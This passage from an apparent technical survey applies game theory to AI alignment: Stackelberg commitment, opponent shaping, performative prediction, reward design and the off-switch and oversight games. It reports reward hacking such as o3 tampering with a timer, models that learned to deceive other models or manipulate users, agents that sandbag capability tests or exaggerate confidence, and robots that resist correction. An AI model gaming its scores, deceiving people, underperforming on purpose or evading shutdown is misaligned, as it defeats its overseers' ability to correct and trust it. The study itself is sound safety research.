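The last round is more informative, because defecting then earns more whatever the other player does and nobody can punish it afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, as a player that maximises its own payoff might. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. The estimates for each model are rough because the frontier models played only one match per game and opponent.

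The last round of a repeated game is a fair test of whether a model best-responds only if the model knows that it is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found cooperation rates of about 90 per cent through round 15 of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the models had not been told when the game would end. When players don't know which round is the last, cooperating with a player who reciprocates can be part of an equilibrium.

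### Error or a different objective

A model that cooperates in a known last round may be trying to maximise the stated payoff and failing, or it may be acting on a different objective. For example, it may value the other player's payoff at λ times its own. With Affonso's payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is a best response under the modified payoffs if λ is above 2/3.

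This objective does not fit Claude Opus 4.6 well. A player with λ above 2/3 should also cooperate with a defector in a single round, but Opus cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection, compared with 92.8 per cent after the other player cooperated. A dislike of unequal payoffs fits better. A player that subtracts μ times the difference between the two payoffs from its own payoff should, when μ is above 0.4, cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Opus might also have punished defection to earn more in later rounds.

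Models' written reasons sometimes suggest an objective other than the game's payoffs. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, found that GPT-4 justified cooperating with a friend in a one-round dilemma by citing shared values. The Claude models in Affonso's study also wrote about fairness in the last round. But a model's written reason may not be what produced its choice, and Affonso could not rule out that the models failed to reason backwards from the end of the game.

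Some behaviour is easier to explain as error. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, and also best for both together. Models without a reasoning step often failed to cooperate, and neither self-interest nor concern for the other player explains this. Reasoning models cooperated in every round.

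The wording of a game can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when they answered without reasoning first. Renaming "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square" cut their cooperation to between 36 and 52 per cent, with the payoffs unchanged. An objective based only on payoffs cannot explain this change. But the labels do not explain why the newer models in Affonso's study cooperated, because their options were neutral letters such as J and F.

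Zero-sum games cannot show whether a model maximises only its own payoff. The other player's payoff in these games is the negative of the model's, so a model that gives it weight λ maximises (1 − λ) times its own payoff. For any λ below 1, its best responses are the same as under pure self-interest. A model can therefore play GENSTRAT's games almost perfectly and still give weight to the other player's payoff.

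Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly to disclosed programs in GENSTRAT, yet it cooperated in 59 per cent of final rounds in Affonso's study. The GENSTRAT result makes it less likely that the model cooperated simply because it was unable to best-respond, but the instructions also differed. GENSTRAT instructed models to maximise their chips, while Affonso's prompts gave only the rules, the history and a request for a choice.

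An experiment to separate the two readings could combine parts of these studies:

1. **Estimate the objective without a game.** The model chooses between pairs of payoffs for itself and a person who makes no decisions. Its choices give estimates of λ and μ.
2. **Predict its play.** The model then plays a single round against a disclosed program that cooperates on behalf of a person. The researchers vary the payoff T for defecting alone. If λ is 0.8 and μ is 0, cooperating is worth 5.4, so the model should cooperate when T is 5 and defect when T is 6.
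3. **Change what should not matter.** The researchers rename the actions, reorder them and allow more time for reasoning. A model with a stable objective should keep switching at the same value of T. If the cooperation is an error, it should vary with the wording or disappear with more reasoning.
4. **Ask for the stated payoff.** The researchers tell the model to maximise only its own points. If it now defects at every T above 3, it was able to best-respond all along.

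*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight language models give to the other player's payoff and to inequality, separately from flaws in how they turn preferences into choices.

The second step is essential because almost any set of choices maximises some sufficiently complicated objective. An estimated objective is informative only if it predicts behaviour in new situations. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each model and topic predicted 94 per cent of seven models' remaining choices between pairs of outcomes. The paper still reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

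## Optimising against agents that learn

A best response is the best choice only while the other players keep their strategies. If they adapt, a player's choice today affects what they do tomorrow. Consider a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose player 1 has been playing D and player 2 has been playing R. Switching to U is a best response, and it raises player 1's payoff from 2 to 3. But player 2's best response to U is L, which lowers player 1's payoff to 1. If player 2 takes one round to react, player 1 earns 3 + 99 = 102 over 100 rounds by switching, and 200 by staying with D.

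### Committing to a strategy

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower best-responds after seeing it. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used such a model to argue that a firm gains by committing to an output level before its rival chooses.

When both players in the game above choose simultaneously, player 1 plays U, which is better in both columns, and player 2 plays L, so player 1 gets 1. If player 1 can commit to D, player 2 plays R and player 1 gets 2.

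The leader can do better with a mixed commitment. If the leader plays U with probability p, the follower's expected payoff is p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most ½. The leader then earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which reaches 2.5 at p = ½. At that point the follower is indifferent, and under the usual definition it breaks ties in the leader's favour. A leader who doubts this can choose p = 0.49 and earn 2.49.

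The leader must be unable to back out, because once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play U every time. The follower also has to know the probabilities without seeing which action they produce.

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, since it can always commit to its equilibrium strategy. The follower may do worse, as it does here, getting 1 under simultaneous play and 0.5 under the even mix. By the minimax theorem, commitment makes no difference in two-player zero-sum games.

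Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best commitment. For each follower action b, find the leader's probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σₐ p(a) · u₁(a, b), subject to Σₐ p(a) · u₂(a, b) ≥ Σₐ p(a) · u₂(a, b′) for every b′.

The constraints make b a best response. Each of these problems is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time, and the leader picks the solution that gives it the highest payoff. In the example, the leader earns at most 1 by making L a best response and 2.5 by making R a best response. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so computing the best commitment can be easier than finding an equilibrium. But the problem becomes NP-hard if the leader is unsure which of several sets of payoffs the follower has.

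### Exploiting a no-regret learner

A leader doesn't need to announce its strategy if the follower learns from experience. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies no-regret learners, followers whose average regret shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Suppose the leader plays U with probability 0.49 in each round. R then earns the learner an average of 0.51 per round and L only 0.49, so each round of L adds 0.02 to its expected regret. A no-regret learner can therefore play L in only a vanishing share of rounds, and the leader's average payoff approaches 2.49.

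The same argument works in any two-player game where none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the others always does at least as well. In such games, the leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, the payoff from its best commitment, whatever no-regret rule the learner uses.

The leader can get more against some learning rules. Many popular methods, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning they nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues exploit this with a game like the following, where the leader chooses the row.

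| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader profits from Right only if it plays Bottom more than half the time, and then the learner prefers Middle. But suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500:

1. After the first half, the learner's totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it has been playing Left.
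2. Fifty rounds of Bottom bring the total for Left down to 0, and the learner switches to Right.
3. The total for Middle rises by 1 per round but catches up only in round 1,000. Until then the leader earns 2 per round.

The leader averages about 0.9 per round. In the original version the 0.1 shrinks as the game gets longer, and the average approaches 1.

The learner has almost no regret at the end. It earned about 0 in total, and it would have earned about the same by always playing Middle or always playing Right. Its mistake shows up only if we look separately at the rounds in which it played Right. The leader played Bottom in all of those rounds, so the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in them.

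Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is calculated from how much the player would have gained, for each action, by replacing that action with the best alternative every time it was used. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret also shrinks to zero, the leader cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. With only two actions, a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. This protection is limited, since the Stackelberg outcome in the first game still halves the follower's payoff.

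The leader's guarantee has limits too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value. A leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs must also discover them by watching how the learner reacts. Learners without swap regret give away less per round than mean-based learners, but their payoffs can be easier to discover. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game with M actions in which finding the best commitment takes polynomially many rounds against any learner without swap regret, but exponentially many against mean-based learners.

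### Shaping how an opponent learns

The leader in these examples knows the game and plans its moves in advance. Opponent shaping builds the same foresight into a learning rule. Write θ¹ and θ² for the parameters of two players' policies, V¹ and V² for their expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ². A naive learner treats the other player as fixed and moves in the direction that raises its own payoff:

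θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²).

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule known as LOLA that instead aims to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the payoff after the opponent's next learning step. If the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, then Δθ² = η∇₂V², and the update becomes approximately

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The extra term multiplies how much the opponent's parameters affect player 1's payoff by how much player 1's parameters change the direction in which the opponent learns.

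In the first game, let p be the leader's probability of U and q the follower's probability of R. The leader's payoff is p + 2q and the follower's is p + q − 2pq. A naive leader's gradient is 1, so it raises p to 1 and gets a payoff of 1 when the follower learns L. LOLA's gradient is 1 + η · 2 · (−2) = 1 − 4η. If the follower's step size η is above ¼, LOLA lowers p instead, the follower learns R, and the leader gets 2. LOLA misses the 2.5 from an even mix because, in its formula, any rise in p makes R less likely, even when p is far below ½.

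Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for cooperating, −2 each for defecting, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for the other player. The players remembered only the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. In 81 per cent of LOLA runs, the players learned tit for tat. In a separate comparison, the researchers mixed the two rules:

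| | Player 2: naive | Player 2: LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Player 1: LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

This table is a game whose actions are learning rules, and LOLA is the best response in both columns. A more elaborate rule, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, scored −1.17 against LOLA, no better than LOLA itself did. These results cover only three rules, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether a broader search could find one that exploits LOLA.

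LOLA has several faults. It needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them from the opponent's moves. In a grid game where cooperating means collecting coins of one's own colour, LOLA agents cooperated about 80 per cent of the time with the true parameters and 60 per cent with estimates. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumptions are inconsistent when two LOLA learners meet, because each models the other as a naive learner that it can shape without being shaped in turn. LOLA can also move away from a stable solution it has already reached. *LOQA* (2024) describes one repair, which blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees. Other repairs train the shaping agent over many of the opponent's updates, so that it can plan more than one step ahead.

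### Shaping between language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used for language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) avoided this problem by training two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on different timescales. The naive learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after every five episodes, so the shaper's reward included the effects of the learner's updates.

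In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners ended with 1 point each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 while its opponent earned 0.10. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had failed to learn a best response to the shaper's final behaviour. A learner can therefore be led into a bad position and stay there, at least for the length of this training. A learner that kept trying other actions might escape.

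The same method helped both players in the stag hunt. Naive pairs averaged 1.30 each because most settled on hunting alone, while pairs with a shaper averaged 3.96 each.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedy, even when they had started out fairly cooperative. In one of their games, two players with private hands of rock, paper or scissors divide some coins, which are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The players exchange messages before proposing a split. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against a fixed, much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to say false things like "scissors beat rock" and claim the coins. The larger model, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. Nobody had trained the smaller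 model to deceive, but it learned to do so because its reward depended on what the larger model did, and false statements could change the larger model's behaviour.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of shaping that needs less computation. It reinforces actions that help the other player if the agent's own recent results have been better than expected, and discourages them if the results have been worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way earned 2.96 per round with each other, compared with 1.0 for agents trained without Advantage Alignment. When the researchers froze these agents and trained new ones to earn as much as possible against them, the new agents learned to cooperate. Each frozen agent was in effect a Stackelberg leader, committed to a policy that made cooperation the best response. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play,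 and the method failed on a model from another family.

Shaping can also emerge without a special rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They traced how cooperation developed:

1. Agents trained against many fixed strategies learned to recognise an opponent and best-respond to it within a single game.
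2. A new agent trained against one of these learned to extort it, by making cooperation worthwhile for the opponent while keeping the larger share.
3. Two extorting agents trained against each other pushed each other towards cooperation.

When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents ended in mutual defection. Others can influence an agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy from the opponent's behaviour.

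But two agents that try to shape each other can also both do badly. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments between several shaping methods. One of the games was Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the worst result is when neither swerves. Two earlier methods always drove straight, having trained only against naive learners, which give way. The paper's new method did not give way either, so its games against them mostly ended in a crash.

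That new method is a learning rule that a computer discovered by trial and error. It uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent using the rule got a naive learner to cooperate in 93 per cent of rounds while cooperating in only 16 per cent itself. Two agents using the rule cooperated almost completely with each other. When the researchers had the agent use its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14 per cent of rounds. The agent had gained from the order in which the strategies changed, as did the leader who switched from Top to Bottom.

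### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can influence people even if its only task is to predict them. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when a program keeps retraining on the data its own predictions produced.

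Suppose an outcome averages 10 + 0.5θ when a program predicts θ. If the program first predicts 0, the average outcome is 10, so it is retrained to predict 10. The average then rises to 15, then 17.5, and the predictions approach 20, where the outcome matches the prediction. If the slope is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the predictions go 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing without limit. A prediction of −20 would match its own outcome, but retraining moves any other prediction further from it.

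Retraining is a form of repeated best response, since each new model is the best one for the data the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the predictions affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error is well behaved. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that regret-minimising methods achieve stability without these conditions. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work, reports that retraining generative models on their own output also converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

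A stable model does not always have the lowest error. Suppose a person clicks on an article with probability 0.6 + 0.2f when the program predicts f. Retraining settles at f = 0.75, which is correct and has an average squared error of 0.1875. But if the program predicts 0.83, the click probability rises to 0.77 and the error falls to 0.183. The prediction is too high, yet the error is lower because the program has made the person more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after accounting for its own influence on people's behaviour. Such a model corresponds to a Stackelberg leader's strategy, while a stable model corresponds to an equilibrium.

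### When training rewards changing people

Ordinary retraining doesn't find the exaggerated prediction because it treats the latest data as fixed. Training rewards a system for changing people when its actions affect their later behaviour and that behaviour counts towards the score used to select the system. Designers can overlook the second condition because selection may happen outside the learning algorithm.

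*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. In the paper's simple test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the intended prediction is 0 for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error and removes the first number's variance from the error one step later, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

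Ordinary training gave the intended answer, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, the learners often made the manipulative prediction. The measure of error had not changed, but learners that had made their own later predictions easier scored higher and were copied.

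In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained with this selection step changed users' interests earlier, faster and further. The researchers tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed. The same incentive can arise without population-based training. A company that trains each recommender only to predict the next click, but keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month, is also selecting for long-term influence.

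Language models can learn to target the people they can influence. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users could be manipulated, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. A test that averages results across users could easily miss the problem. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the study is better evidence of what training rewards than of how often people would be harmed.

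Removing every incentive to influence people would also remove useful influence, such as the shaping that led stag hunters to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions, which works when drivers heed the warnings and so make its predictions false. If its designers score it on how few collisions occur, training rewards it for changing drivers' behaviour in a way that helps the drivers, but if they score it on the accuracy of its warnings, it does better when drivers ignore it.

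## Setting rewards for an agent that will maximise them

A designer who chooses a reward and then trains an agent on it is like the leader in a Stackelberg game, who moves first, and the trained agent is like the follower. The way to judge a reward is therefore to work out which behaviour earns the most of it and how much the designer values that behaviour. Even a reward that looks sensible can be maximised by behaviour the designer values little.

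### Rewarding only the measurable part

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between x hours of work that the designer can measure and y hours that the designer cannot. The designer values the result at √x + √y. The best division is x = y = 5, with a value of 2√5, or about 4.47. If the reward is √x, the agent's best response is x = 10 and y = 0, and the value is only √10, or about 3.16. Any other reward that keeps rising with x leads to the same best response.

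The damage may not show at first. If the agent starts at x = 1 and gradually moves hours to measured work, the value rises from 4 to 4.47 at x = 5, falls back to 4 at x = 9, and drops to 3.16 when the agent moves the last hour.

Employers face the same problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would neglect creative thinking and communication skills, and that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well. In their model, a worker will work some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between tasks, so the employer only has to say what to do. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker is no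 longer indifferent and spends every hour on that task.

The proof assumes that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work. In the example above, the job still has some value without that work, so whether the bonus helps depends on how many hours the worker would put in without the bonus. If that number is h, an even split is worth √(2h), which is more than 3.16 when h is more than 5.

A fixed wage has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning, because an agent learns nothing from a constant reward. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies carry over more easily. An employer can give one worker the measurable tasks and strong incentives, and give another worker the other tasks. The employer can also forbid activities that compete for the worker's time.

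Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when the loss from an incomplete reward has no limit. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the reward rises with only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, as y did. The loss can be as large as we like under two conditions:

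- For any given level of value, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Suppose x + y can be at most 10 and the value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), which meets the first condition. At x = y = 5, the value is about −0.01. An agent that maximises x lowers the value to about −1 if y cannot fall below 0, and to about −148 if y can fall to −5. But if the value is simply x + y, the first condition fails and maximising x loses no value, because any reduction in y is matched by an equal increase in x.

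The theorem also assumes that the reward never changes. In the 10-hour example, rewarding measured work helps from x = 1 to x = 5, and the designer should then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the reward to favour whatever currently matters most brings steady improvement, provided the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. The designer must also know what matters most, and the agent must not obstruct the updates.

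Adding something to a reward can do as much harm as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a step towards the goal can lead an agent to abandon the goal. In a simplified case, an agent needs a key to open a chest, which gives a reward of 100. Opening the chest uses up the key, and the next chance comes 50 steps later, so opening chests earns about 2 per step. If the designer also gives a reward of 5 per step for holding the key, the agent maximises its reward by keeping the key and never opening the chest.

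Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 did this in 30 per cent of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. The rate was 0.7 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the model could see their scoring code. An agent can best-respond to a score only if it knows or can learn what raises it.

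Later that year Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. In one version of the tasks, GPT-5 passed the tests 76 per cent of the time. Passing always required violating the instructions, so this figure does not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary use. Newer models may also behave differently.

### Inspections and penalties

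A designer who cannot measure everything can check some of the work. Suppose an agent gains 1 by taking a shortcut. If an inspector catches it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty of 4. With inspection probability p, the shortcut is worth

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−4) = 1 − 5p,

and honest work is worth 0. The agent's best response is to refrain once p is above 0.2. For a gain g and a penalty c, the threshold is g/(g + c).

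This calculation assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff and weighs the gain against the penalty as the designer supposes. If the shortcut is really worth 3 to the agent, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. The agent also responds to the probability of inspection it expects, which may differ from the true one. Finally, the calculation assumes that inspections detect every shortcut. If they detect only half, the threshold doubles to 0.4, and if they detect fewer than a fifth, even constant inspection would not deter the agent.

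The inspector has incentives too. Suppose each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.5 and each undetected shortcut lowers it by 5. If both sides choose simultaneously, then in the only equilibrium the inspector checks 20 per cent of the time and the agent takes the shortcut 10 per cent of the time. The inspector's average loss is then 0.5 per round. If the inspector can commit to checking 21 per cent of the time, the agent never takes the shortcut and the average loss falls to about 0.1.

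The effect of a harsher penalty also depends on whether the inspector can commit. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 lowers the threshold to 0.1, so a committed inspector can halve the number of checks. Without commitment, the harsher penalty only makes the inspector check less often. The agent still takes the shortcut 10 per cent of the time, because its equilibrium probability of doing so depends on the inspector's payoffs.

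A designer might save effort by checking only the cases in which the agent reports low confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agent may then exaggerate its confidence if its reward depends on both reporting confidence accurately and acting without approval. Suppose the agent loses the squared difference between its reported and true chance of success, and gains 0.04 for being allowed to act alone, which requires a report of at least 0.8. If its true chance is 0.7, it loses 0.01 and gains 0.04 by reporting 0.8. It exaggerates whenever its true chance is between 0.6 and 0.8, because the loss is then less than 0.04.

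A designer who expects this can require a higher report. If the agent must report 1 to act alone, it does so only when its true chance is at least 0.8, so it acts alone in the right cases even though its reports are false. But this works only if the designer knows that acting alone is worth exactly 0.04 to the agent.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is certain of its objective usually has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show in *The Off-Switch Game* how uncertainty about the objective can remove this incentive. In the game, a robot tries to maximise U, the value of an action to a human, without knowing U. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance picks U at the start and only the human knows it. The robot can act at once, switch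 itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action only if U is not negative. Suppose the robot believes that U is 2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3:

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7(2) − 0.3(3) = 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.7(2) + 0.3(0) = 1.4 |

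Waiting is the best response because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that against a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This result depends on the human's decision being linked to U. If the human pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of the other two choices, so it could not beat both.

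One objection is that people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 1.4 − 2.3e, so the robot should act at once if e is above 0.39. This threshold falls to about 0.07 if the robot is 95 per cent sure that U is 2, and to zero if it is certain of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the objection, and point out that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

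*The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts an argument by Ryan Carey that a robot with mistaken initial beliefs may resist correction even though its designers built it to defer. In the example above, a robot that wrongly rules out a negative U expects to gain nothing by waiting. *The Veto Variable* also notes the original paper's caveat that a robot with other ways to learn about U may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

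Finally, the robot may know things the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. For example, a robot that has tested a program thoroughly may expect the human, who has seen only a summary, to reject it by mistake. Acting without permission can then be better for both of them. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff under optimal play, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often. A designer who wants the robot to defer therefore cannot rely on better information alone.

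### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to tasks with many steps. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action, and the agent chooses to carry it out or ask the human. At the same time, the human chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent's incentive to ask.

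Their guarantee has two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which extends potential games to many steps. If π is the agent's policy and σ is the human's, their expected total rewards from any state then have the form

V_agent = Φ(π, σ) + A(σ) and V_human = Φ(π, σ) + H(π).

The second condition is that H does not fall when the agent stops asking in some state and acts instead.

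Suppose the agent would benefit from ceasing to ask in a single state. A does not depend on the agent's policy, so the gain must come from a rise in Φ. H has not fallen, so the human's total must rise too. Under these conditions, the agent never gains from such a change while the human loses.

The conditions are hard to satisfy. If an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and nothing for preventing harm, it may gain by not asking while the human loses 5, so a game with these rewards cannot satisfy both conditions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then the guarantee is true by definition.

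Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward is always within κ of a shared reward, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, which could be more than the whole task is worth.

In the main experiment, one language model acted as the agent and another took the human's place, and both were trained with the same reward. The tasks included giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask in 99.4 per cent of risky states and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. This shows that two learners with matching rewards can coordinate, but a designer cannot set a real person's rewards in the same way.

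### Agents with unknown abilities and aims

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a desired result. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose abilities, information and preferences the designer does not know. The designer announces how rewards or permissions will depend on the agent's report, such as its interview answers or test score. An agent can hide an ability but cannot demonstrate one it lacks.

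A version of the revelation principle applies to schemes of this kind. Whatever a designer can achieve with any such scheme, it can also achieve with one in which every agent does best to report truthfully and then act as recommended. The designer can therefore limit its search to schemes with this property, but these schemes must also deter agents from misreporting and then disobeying the recommendation.

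In one application, the right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent sees θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. It can take any action up to its capability c, and the designer can impose a lower cap. For an agent whose type the designer knows, the best cap is the smaller of c and 1 − b. Suppose there are two equally likely types:

| Agent | Capability | Bias | Best cap if known |
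|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Stronger | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With these caps, the stronger agent would do better to underperform on the capability test and get the looser cap. The designer's best option is to give both agents a cap of about 0.71, so the test achieves nothing. If the two biases were swapped, the caps would be 0.6 and 0.9. The stronger agent would then have no reason to hide its ability, and the test would be as good as knowing each agent's type. The usefulness of such tests therefore depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased, which is an empirical question.

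Another application is deciding how much power to give a monitor that knows the agent's bias but not θ, and has a bias of its own. The monitor could approve or reject the agent (with a default action of ½ after a rejection), limit the agent's actions, or set the agent's reward. The table shows the human's average squared error when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| Monitor's power | Agent's bias is 0.3 | Agent has no bias |
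|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set the reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the reward steers the agent to the monitor's preferred action, θ + 0.1. This improves a badly biased agent but makes an unbiased one worse.

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that leads even a biased monitor to get exactly θ from the agent. If the monitor picks the wrong reward from the menu, the agent sometimes takes an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. But the scheme works only if the agent best-responds exactly. Suppose the extreme action is 1.8, θ is 0.99 and the monitor has picked the right reward. An agent that mistakenly chooses 1.8 loses only about 0.016, while the human's squared error rises from 0 to about 0.66.

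### When the true values are not the best reward

A designer who knows exactly what users want may still do better with a reward that differs from those preferences. Training a language model usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If the original model gives an answer with probability ρ and that answer earns reward r, the best response is to give the answer with probability proportional to ρ · e^(r/β).

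*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of r as a Stackelberg problem. In its example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one the other 10 per cent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

| Reward for slanted, neutral | Probability of neutral answer | User's average value |
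|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (the true values) | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 0, 3 | 0.69 | 1.69 |

Exaggerating the difference helps overcome the model's original habit. The paper proves that if rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum B, the best reward gives B to every answer the user values above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value the trained model delivers. With B = 3, the second row is optimal, because its average of 1.69 lies between the values of the two answers.

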